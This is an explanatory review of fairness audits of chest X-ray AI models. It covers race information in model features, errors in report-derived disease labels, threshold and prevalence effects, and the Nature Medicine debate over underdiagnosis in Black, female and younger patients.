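Lotter tested setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view on real data. Lotfinia and colleagues report that this reduced the underdiagnosis difference between race groups. A hospital can make this adjustment without knowing a patient's race.

Models may also use brightness to predict race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a model could predict race from the number of pixels at each brightness level, with no information about shape. Sutariya and Petersen report that it could. Brightness depends on the machine and its settings as well as on the patient's body, so this result doesn't show which of them the signal comes from.

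In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound, including at other institutions. They predicted race less well and often failed to predict it at other institutions. The paper attributes the race predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Race prediction from chest X-rays works much better across hospitals, so the practices of a single hospital can't fully explain it.

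### Features can contain race without affecting the diagnosis

Gichoya and colleagues show only that networks can predict race, but they conclude that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that affect patients. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* why that conclusion doesn't follow from the ability to predict race.

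Suppose a disease model has only two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its disease score is their sum:

| Patient | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Disease score (*x*₁ + *x*₂) | Difference (*x*₁ − *x*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ill, group B | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Healthy, group A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Healthy, group B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A new classifier can predict race perfectly from the difference between the model's features even when the disease score is the same for both groups and race has no effect on the diagnosis. Successful prediction therefore doesn't show whether the model uses race. If a classifier can't predict race from the features at all, the model probably isn't using it.

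The amount of race information in frozen features also varies. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, distinguished Black from White patients in MIMIC-CXR with an average AUROC of 0.83, using features from six models that had not been trained on those images. Sutariya and Petersen reached 0.64 with features from a disease model. They used four race groups, including Hispanic patients, and one image per patient, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both are well below the 0.98 for a network trained to predict race.

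Some of the race information in disease models does not come from learning about disease. Sutariya and Petersen note that Glocker's disease models contained about as much race information as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

### Testing whether the diagnosis uses race

Glocker and colleagues proposed combining three further tests. They applied these tests to CheXpert and 183,207 MIMIC-CXR images, using a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. The table shows the underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR, including a check with a model trained at Stanford.

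| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Model trained on CheXpert instead | 19% | 19% | 25% |
| Original model, resampled test set | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Model also trained to predict race and sex | 18% | 19% | 27% |

Resampling changes only the test set. The researchers drew images so that the race groups were equal in size and had similar ages and disease rates. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 6 percentage points to 1, but for pleural effusion, the share of cases the model caught was still 5 points lower in Black patients. The Stanford-trained model had the same gap as the Boston one, which also suggests that much of the gap comes from the test patients rather than from something the model learned in Boston.

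Multitask learning trains one network to predict disease, race and sex from shared features. AUROC for No Finding stayed the same or fell slightly in every group, though it should have risen if race helps to detect disease. The underdiagnosis gap between groups grew to 9 points, and the gap in detecting effusion grew from 5 to 12. A network whose features encode race may therefore perform less evenly across groups, even when race doesn't help it detect disease. This was a single comparison, so some of the change could come from randomness in training.

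**Feature inspection** reduces a model's features to a few main directions of variation, then tests whether the directions that separate ill from healthy patients also separate racial groups. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary of the results, the disease models showed small but statistically significant differences between races.

The differences were larger in a foundation model, a network trained on many images so that others can adapt it to different tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. On CheXpert images, the model's features differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or races, versus 4 of 12 for an ordinary disease model. Classifiers built on the foundation model also did about 11% worse than their own average at detecting effusion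 in Black patients, measured by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The ordinary model had an advantage, though, because it was trained on images from the same hospital.

### Removing race from the features

To test whether a disease classifier used race, Kim and colleagues used linear regression to predict each feature from race, subtracted the prediction and retrained the classifier. With two groups, this gives both groups the same average features. They repeated the process for 24 patient attributes and measured how much AUROC fell across ten findings.

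| Attribute removed | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Average loss in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Black or White race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The features contained a lot of information about race and sex, but removing it barely lowered the classifiers' performance. Removing age information lowered performance more, by 0.012. Age is closely related to findings such as an enlarged heart, so a model that uses signs of age may be using real medical information. Yang and colleagues (2024) likewise warn against removing an attribute that causes disease.

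Race could still affect which patients' illness the model misses, even though the loss for race was small. If a model gave Black patients higher No Finding scores overall, removing race could close the gap in missed illness while hardly changing AUROC. The removal was also incomplete, because a more flexible classifier could still predict race afterwards with an AUROC of 0.91.

Removing race barely changed the AUROC gap between four race groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. That gap may be mostly noise, since the average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every group.

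To change what the model could learn about race, Lotfinia and colleagues trained some encoders on X-rays paired with reports stripped of demographic terms. For other encoders, they added a sentence to the reports giving the patient's race, sex and age group. False positive rates differed between race groups in both cases.

Sutariya and Petersen cropped the images to the lungs. On the Boston images, this made no difference to how well a classifier could predict race. On the Stanford images, the AUROC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss in disease detection. But the race classifier was trained on Boston images, so the AUROC could have fallen because the classifier transferred less well, rather than because the features contained less information about race.

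### Whether models that encode more race have larger gaps

Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern across many models in their 2024 study. They trained 3,456 on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of:

- four labels: No Finding, effusion, collapsed lung and enlarged heart
- four attributes: age, race, sex, and sex and race combined
- six training methods
- twelve settings, such as how fast the network learns
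- three random starts

Researchers froze each model's features, trained a classifier on them to predict the demographic attribute, and compared the classifier's AUROC with the model's fairness gap. They left out models that detected disease poorly.

| Label | Attribute | Correlation (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
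| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Models whose features contained more information about an attribute had larger gaps. However, each correlation was based on far fewer than 3,456 models. The published p-values imply about 24 to 34 models per correlation, which would fit the 36 models that each combination had under ordinary training, minus those that performed poorly.

The correlation between encoding and fairness is consistent with shortcuts but doesn't prove them. The training settings could affect both, for example if some settings produce networks that pick up more detail of every kind. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* also relies on this correlation. The X-rays it uses to demonstrate the method come from the National Institutes of Health and have no race data.

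Kim and colleagues found no such pattern for race. One of the two models that depended most on race had the smallest race gap. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Kim and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC, while Yang and colleagues measured gaps in error rates at a threshold.

### Corrections that fail at other hospitals

Five of the six training methods in the 2024 study are designed to make models fairer or more reliable on new data. Some give more weight to smaller groups or groups on which the model performs worse. Others use adversarial training, like FairLLaVA, to make the patient's group harder to predict from the model's features.

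These methods worked well on Boston patients. For enlarged heart, ordinary models had a 20-point gap in missed cases between the youngest and oldest groups, and some corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUROC. This is more encouraging than the 2022 comparison of training methods, in which strong penalties for unequal error rates lowered AUROC for everyone. However, among models for No Finding, those with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences between groups in how accurate their predicted probabilities were.

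Yang and colleagues tested the models on five collections from other hospitals. Models that detected disease well in Boston usually did so elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable predictor of fairness elsewhere. For effusion and age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere were strongly correlated (*R* = 0.98). For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute had a negative correlation, and three had only a weak positive one.

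Moving a model to another hospital can create a gap between groups if the move affects one group more than another. One No Finding model trained at Stanford had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points.

A developer with data from only one hospital may get smaller gaps elsewhere by choosing the model whose features contain the least information about the demographic attribute, rather than the model with the smallest gap at that hospital. Yang and colleagues found that this approach gave smaller gaps across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. An adversarial method gave the best average result. The evidence for race comes only from Stanford, the one outside collection with race data.

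Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test outside models on their own patients, and to train their own models if they have enough data (Trafton, MIT News).

### What errors in recorded race do to these tests

All of these tests count a prediction as correct when it matches the hospital's record. Suppose again that a share *p* of one recorded group and *q* of the other truly belong to it. If the errors are random,

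measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*p* + *q* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With the error rates from Klinger's survey of primary care clinics, *p* + *q* − 1 was about 0.87, so even a network that always identified the patient's own answer would have a measured AUROC of only 0.93. Gichoya and colleagues measured 0.98 for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR. If the errors are random, *p* + *q* − 1 must be at least 0.96 to allow that result.

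The Boston records may be better than the clinics' records. Excluding Hispanic patients and those with unknown race probably also removed many doubtful entries. But the errors may not be random. Suppose 100 patients describe themselves as Black, and a clerk who judges by appearance records 20 of them as White. If the network's predictions follow traits related to appearance, it may also predict White for those 20. Its predictions would then match all 100 records but differ from how 20 of the patients describe themselves. High accuracy therefore limits how many random errors there can be, but it can't show that the records match patients' identities.

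Random errors affect the correlations in the 2024 study less. They shrink the fairness gap and the part of the AUROC above 0.5, each by a factor that is roughly constant across models, so the correlation between the two stays about the same.

Removing race from the features is more sensitive to errors in the recorded race. With Klinger's rates, the average difference between recorded groups is 0.87 of the true difference. The correction is applied to 70.9% of Black patients and, wrongly, to 1.2% of others, so it removes 0.87 × (0.709 − 0.012), or about 61%, of the true difference. The other 39% stays in the features, but a linear classifier tested against the hospital's records would detect almost none of it.

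## Other causes of a gap: disease labels, prevalence and thresholds

Even if the hospital had recorded every patient's race and age correctly, an audit could find a gap between groups that doesn't come from an unfair model. The software that produces the disease labels makes mistakes, disease is more common in some groups than others, and all groups usually share one threshold.

### From report to disease label

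Most MIMIC-CXR audits take their disease labels from the CheXpert labeler, a program that shares its name with Stanford's X-ray collection. It processes the text of the report, not the image. Johnson and colleagues ran it on the impression, the radiologist's short summary, in the 82.4% of reports that have one. They used the longer findings section for another 12.5% and the last section of the report for the rest.

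The program works in three steps:

1. **Extraction.** It searches for every mention of a finding, including synonyms and abbreviations such as "ptx" for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung.
2. **Classification.** It marks each mention as positive, uncertain or negative, based on the surrounding words.
3. **Aggregation.** It combines all mentions of the same finding. A positive mention outweighs an uncertain one, which outweighs a negative one.

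Each study then has one of four values for each label:

| Value | Meaning | Example from a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | "A large pleural effusion" |
| 0 | Absent | "No pneumothorax" |
| −1 | Uncertain | "The cardiac contours are stable" |
| Blank | Not mentioned | |

The program assigns No Finding only if every other label except Support Devices is negative or unmentioned, and the text contains no phrase from a list of further abnormalities. An X-ray that shows only a pacemaker counts as No Finding. A report that mentions hyperinflation (overexpanded lungs) but no acute disease does not count, because hyperinflation is on the list. None of the other 13 labels fits that report either, and 2,414 studies have no label at all.

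This rule affects the underdiagnosis rate, because auditors normally count every X-ray without the No Finding label as abnormal. A single uncertain mention is enough to prevent that label. For example, if a report describes clear lungs and stable cardiac contours, the word "stable" makes a heart label uncertain, so the X-ray isn't labeled No Finding. A model that outputs No Finding for this X-ray may well be right, but the audit counts its output as a missed illness.

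### Uncertain and unmentioned findings

For the other labels, each audit team decides how to treat uncertain and blank values. Lotfinia and colleagues leave out an X-ray for any finding that is uncertain, and count unmentioned findings as absent. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* counts uncertain fractures and collapsed lungs as absent. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* counts uncertain values as absent for all its labels. It also runs a different labeling program, CheXbert, on the findings section, so its labels can differ from the released ones for the same X-ray.

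Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays are positive for a finding, 30 are uncertain and 920 are negative or blank. The model flags 40 of the positive X-rays, 15 of the uncertain ones and 46 of the negative or blank ones.

| Uncertain X-rays | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 40 / 50 = 80% | 46 / 920 = 5.0% |
| Counted as negative | 40 / 50 = 80% | 61 / 950 = 6.4% |
| Counted as positive | 55 / 80 = 69% | 46 / 920 = 5.0% |

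How uncertain labels are handled can change a fairness gap if radiologists express doubt more often about one group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) checked this in Stanford's data and found that uncertain labels were not disproportionately common in any group. It concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps it measured. That conclusion is too strong, because labels that aren't marked uncertain can also be wrong.

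### How often the labels are wrong

One way to check the program is to compare its labels with those that a single radiologist assigned to the reports in the official test set. The radiologist used a stricter rule for No Finding, which required that the impression mention no abnormality, whether or not it was on the list. If a report said only that nothing had changed since the last X-ray, the radiologist marked No Finding as uncertain.

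These annotations can reveal mistakes in turning a report into labels, but not disease that the original radiologist missed, because they are based on the same report. They come from only one annotator, so they also don't show how often two radiologists would disagree. Nearly all of the 293 test patients have a finding, which leaves few normal X-rays for comparing the program's accuracy between race groups.

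*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* cites an F1 score of 54.3% for the program's No Finding label on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 76.9% on Stanford's data. For the study, a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the program had labeled No Finding, about 200 for each sex in each of three race groups. The radiologist agreed with the label for 64.1% of the reports. Accuracy differed significantly by age but not by race or sex.

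This is somewhat reassuring about race, but with about 400 reports per race group, the check could easily have missed a difference of up to 7 percentage points between two groups. It also covered only X-rays labeled No Finding, which the underdiagnosis rate excludes. The radiologist didn't look for normal X-rays that the program failed to label No Finding, and those mistakes directly affect the rate.

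In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) compared labels with the images. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 MIMIC-CXR images, 20 for each of six labels. The table shows how often they agreed with the label.

| Label | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85% | 80% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% | 95% |
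| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% |
| Collapsed lung | 30% | 40% |
| Lung lesion | 15% | 30% |
| **All six** | **52%** | **59%** |

At least one reviewing radiologist disputed the label for each of 71 images. The researchers checked the written reports and judged that they supported the reviewer in 61 cases, so most of the errors probably arose when the program processed the report. In one example, the program assigned pneumonia although the radiologist who wrote the report had found no sign of it.

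With 20 images per label, these percentages are rough. For No Finding, 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from 64% to 95%. The sample also had the same number of images for each label, so the overall figure doesn't apply to MIMIC-CXR as a whole. Rafferty and colleagues did not link the images to MIMIC-IV, so their review doesn't show whether labels are less accurate for some groups.

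### How equal label errors can create a gap

A labeling program can be equally accurate for two groups and still create a gap between them. Suppose that in both groups, a model misses 20% of abnormal X-rays and correctly outputs No Finding for 80% of normal ones, while the labeling program wrongly withholds No Finding from 20% of normal X-rays, independently of the model's errors. If group B is healthier than group A, a larger share of its X-rays labeled abnormal are actually normal. The model outputs No Finding for most of these, and each one is counted as a miss, so the measured miss rate is higher for group B.

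| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly abnormal X-rays | 700 | 500 |
| Normal X-rays that the audit counts as abnormal | 60 | 100 |
| No Finding outputs, truly abnormal | 140 | 100 |
| No Finding outputs, normal but counted as abnormal | 48 | 80 |
| **True underdiagnosis rate** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **Measured underdiagnosis rate** | 188 / 760 = **25%** | 180 / 600 = **30%** |

If the labeling program marks a normal X-ray as diseased and the model correctly reads it as normal, the model is counted as missing a diagnosis. This affects a healthier group more because it has more normal X-rays to mislabel. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients and younger patients have a larger share of X-rays labeled No Finding, so this effect would raise their measured underdiagnosis rates.

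A 2025 conference abstract, *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues), gives some evidence that label errors enlarge the gaps. It used 243,331 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR to compare models trained on the CheXpert labeler's output with models trained on labels that a large language model extracted from the reports. The table shows the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients.

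| Model | CheXpert labeler | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 7.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Classifier on RAD-DINO features | 8.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Classifier on Google's CXR Foundation features | 6.6 points | 5.4 points |

Gaps between women and men fell by about a quarter on average, and gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 fell by 35% to 46%. Khosravi and colleagues suggest that the new labels are more accurate and consistent. The larger drop for age fits the mechanism in the invented example, because the share of No Finding labels differs more by age than by race.

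The abstract doesn't specify which labels the researchers used for testing. If the test labels changed too, part of the original gap was measurement error. If only the training labels changed, the models performed more evenly across groups. Either way, about three quarters of the race gap remained, so the errors that the language model fixed can't explain most of it.

Label errors are a particular problem for small groups. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels used to evaluate trained models. On every dataset, calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. When the task was to predict income, flipping 10% of the labels changed calibration error by at least 20%.

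The researchers also flipped training labels and found the same pattern, even with training methods designed to tolerate label errors. Their data were census and credit records, online comments and everyday photographs, so the size of the effect may differ for X-rays. But in any field, an audit of a small group relies on few labels, so a few wrong ones can change the group's measured error rate.

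### The exchange in *Nature Medicine*

In 2022, *Nature Medicine* published two critical responses to the 2021 audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who had found higher underdiagnosis rates in Black, female and younger patients. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, don't claim that the models are fair. They argue that the study can't establish whether the models are biased, because patient groups can differ in several ways:

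| Difference | What it means | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Groups differ in size or in characteristics such as age | Resample or reweight the data, or adjust thresholds |
| Prevalence | A disease is more common in one group | The same |
| Annotation | Similar images get different labels in different groups | Relabel the images |

Differences in annotation, unlike differences in population or prevalence, give the same signs in an image different disease labels in different groups. The model then learns from contradictory examples, and no reweighting can correct that.

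Bernhardt and colleagues expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates in groups that differ as much as those in Stanford's data. Among women over 40, they report that the share of No Finding labels is 7% for White women and 9% for Asian and Black women. Among women under 40, it is 15% for White, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black women.

According to Lotfinia and colleagues' summary, a related criticism appears in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), where Mukherjee, Shen and Liu argue that researchers must account for confounding factors before attributing a difference to a group. A confounding factor, such as age, both differs between the groups and affects the model's errors.

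Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both criticisms in a joint reply in the same journal. They had already argued in their 2021 paper that missed illness puts a group at a disadvantage whatever the cause.

Bernhardt and colleagues anticipate this argument. They accept that the consequences for patients could be equally harmful, but point out that the right remedy depends on the cause and that biased labels make it hard to tell whether a model is biased.

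The original paper's argument is stronger for a hospital deciding whether to use a model for triage, because missed illness delays treatment whatever the cause of the gap. But the critics are right that the gap alone gives a developer too little information to fix the model. If the labels are wrong in different ways for different groups, even the hospital can't rely on the measured rates.

### One threshold for groups with different illnesses

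Bernhardt and colleagues leave out a step in the prevalence argument. The underdiagnosis rate is calculated only from abnormal X-rays, so having fewer sick patients doesn't by itself change a group's rate. The rate changes if the sick patients in one group are less severely ill. It can also change if the model recognizes the group from the image and scores its members as healthier because most of them are healthy.

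This example shows the effect of severity. The model applies one threshold and treats the same kind of X-ray the same way in both groups.

| Type of X-ray | Share with a No Finding output | Number in group A | Number in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe abnormality | 10% | 400 | 200 |
| Mild abnormality | 40% | 200 | 200 |
| Normal, with signs of aging | 60% | 200 | 150 |
| Normal, completely clear | 90% | 200 | 450 |
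| **Underdiagnosis rate** | | 120 / 600 = **20%** | 100 / 400 = **25%** |
| **False alarm rate** | | 100 / 400 = **25%** | 105 / 600 = **18%** |

Group B has more missed illness and fewer false alarms, as Black patients did in the audits. Here, this happens even though the model does not use group membership.

The model still misses a larger share of sick patients in group B. To lower that group's underdiagnosis rate to 20%, a developer could set a separate threshold for group B at which the model misses 30% of mild abnormalities instead of 40%. Two patients with identical X-rays could then get different results because of their race. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* warns that decisions adjusted this way are unlikely to match the thresholds in clinical guidelines.

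Lotfinia and colleagues' results are consistent with a threshold effect. If one group has lower scores, it should have both a lower false positive rate and a lower true positive rate. In the Boston data, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest true positive rate in 60 of 117 models, about twice the 29 expected by chance.

Among patients under 40, the median model raised a false alarm on 13% of X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. It caught 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. However, differences in the true positive rate between race groups were not statistically significant at either hospital, so the evidence for more missed findings is weaker than the evidence for fewer false alarms.

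Lotfinia and colleagues therefore recommend checking the threshold before retraining a model. They did not test whether new thresholds would remove the gaps without harming any group.

### When radiologists miss more illness in one group

Bernhardt and colleagues object mainly to the test labels. The 2021 audit split each dataset at random, so if radiologists underdiagnose a group, the training and test labels contain the same mistakes. Testing against those labels could then make a model that copies the mistakes look fair and one that corrects them look unfair.

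In a hypothetical test set, groups A and B each have 500 abnormal and 500 normal X-rays. Radiologists recognize every abnormality in group A but miss 100 of the 500 in group B, so the test labels list those 100 as No Finding. A fair model misses 20% of abnormal X-rays in both groups. An unfair model does the same in group A, but in group B it also misses all 100 that the radiologists missed. Both models raise false alarms on 10% of truly normal X-rays.

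| | Group A, either model | Group B, fair model | Group B, unfair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, all abnormal X-rays | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 180 of 500 |
| **True underdiagnosis rate** | **20%** | **20%** | **36%** |
| Missed, X-rays with a recorded abnormality | 100 of 500 | 80 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| **Measured underdiagnosis rate** | **20%** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **Measured false alarm rate** | 50 / 500 = **10%** | 130 / 600 = **22%** | 50 / 600 = **8%** |

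The audit shows no underdiagnosis gap for the unfair model, although the true gap is 16 percentage points. This supports the critics' claim that a biased test set can hide a model's unfairness.

Their claim that a fair model can look unfair is also correct, but in this example the apparent unfairness is in the false alarm rate. The fair model flags 80 X-rays with abnormalities that the radiologists missed, and the audit counts all 80 as false alarms, but the model's underdiagnosis rate doesn't rise. If the radiologists had mostly missed abnormalities that are hard for the model too, group B's measured underdiagnosis rate would fall below group A's, because those difficult cases would no longer count towards it.

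If radiologists miss more illness in one group, the test labels will mark more of that group's sick patients as healthy, and a fair model should have more false alarms for that group. The audits on MIMIC-CXR found fewer false alarms for Black patients, so missed diagnoses in the test data are unlikely to explain the race gap on their own. If radiologists do miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

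Bernhardt and colleagues also see a contradiction in the 2021 study. A reader can trust the measured gap only if the test labels are largely correct. The training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely correct too, and the model could not have learned its bias from them. This is a good argument against blaming biased labels, but the model could still be unfair because it had too few training images of a group or used race as a shortcut.

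A model can learn to underdiagnose one group only if it can distinguish that group's images from others. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tested this with mammograms by changing 30% of one class's labels in one subgroup. The effect on fairness depended on the subgroup's size and how easily a model could recognize it. The researchers also warn about errors in the validation data that developers use to choose thresholds. Their results may not apply to race because their subgroups differed in imaging hardware, although networks can recognize race in chest X-rays very well.

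An auditor testing for missed diagnoses needs evidence that doesn't depend on the radiologist's report. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* linked X-rays to hospital stays and checked whether patients with the same predicted probability of No Finding had similar in-hospital mortality and lengths of stay. The study reports differences for patients in the Other race group and between age groups, but none between Black and White patients. The last result is only weak evidence against missed diagnoses in Black patients, because treatment and discharge practices also affect both outcomes.

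### Checking for confounding

An auditor can check for a known confounding factor by comparing groups only among patients who are similar on that factor. Lotfinia and colleagues compared false positive rates within each hospital, then also within the same X-ray view, the same age group, or both. The table shows how many of their 117 models had a significant average difference in each comparison.

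| Patients compared within the same | Race | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 114 | 116 |
| Hospital and view | 102 | 117 |
| Hospital and age group | 103 | 18 |
| Hospital, view and age group | 88 | 38 |

Most of the differences between insurance groups disappeared among patients of similar age. The median difference was then 6.3 percentage points, barely more than the 5.4 expected by chance. Patients aged 60 and over account for 81% of the images from Medicare patients, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance.

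Most of the race differences remained, so age and view don't fully explain them. This answers part of Mukherjee and colleagues' criticism, but patients of the same age can still differ in how ill they are. These results also concern false alarms for 13 findings, so they don't directly show what would happen to the underdiagnosis rate for No Finding.

Anatomical differences can also be a confounding factor. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) examines breast tissue, which can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray. If that makes disease harder to see, a model could miss it more often in women even if the labels were perfect and the sexes had equal disease rates.

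### Balancing the test set

Another approach is to change the mix of patients in the test set. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets to account for race imbalance, age and disease prevalence, which reduced some of the differences in error rates. This supports Bernhardt and colleagues' view that differences in population and prevalence contribute to the gaps, though all three critics also worked on the resampling study.

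*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, from August 2026, uses a version of the same method. The researchers resampled MIMIC-CXR test data so that Asian, Black and White patients were equally represented, while keeping the prevalence of each disease fixed. They did the same for sex and X-ray view. This also removes a problem with comparing each group to the overall average, which White patients would otherwise dominate.

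In this study, researchers tested whether the way developers adapt a pretrained model affects its fairness. They kept RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, unchanged and added one of three components to detect eight findings. The simplest uses RAD-DINO's final output directly, and another passes that output through a small network. The third, attention pooling, combines information from several of RAD-DINO's layers.

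| Added component | AUROC, No Finding | AUROC, pneumonia | AUROC, identifying Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.893 |
| Small network | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Attention pooling | 0.840 | 0.855 | 0.946 |

Attention pooling gave the best detection of every finding, but it didn't consistently reduce the gaps between groups. Compared with using RAD-DINO's output directly, it reduced the race gaps for lung lesions but increased them for pneumonia. Among the sets of layers the researchers tried, the earliest contained the least information about race but produced the largest gaps, which is further evidence that a model's ability to identify race doesn't determine how fair it is.

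The researchers attribute the remaining gaps to the model because the test set was balanced to give the groups the same disease rates. The balancing doesn't fully justify that conclusion, since the cases may still differ in severity. A group with milder pneumonia would have a lower AUROC even if the model treated every image the same way.

Balancing prevalence also matters less for AUROC than for some other measures, because AUROC doesn't depend directly on how many X-rays have the finding. The study doesn't report error rates at a threshold, the measure on which earlier audits found the clearest race gaps. Its balanced test set would be more informative about the dispute in *Nature Medicine* if the researchers also calculated each group's underdiagnosis rate.
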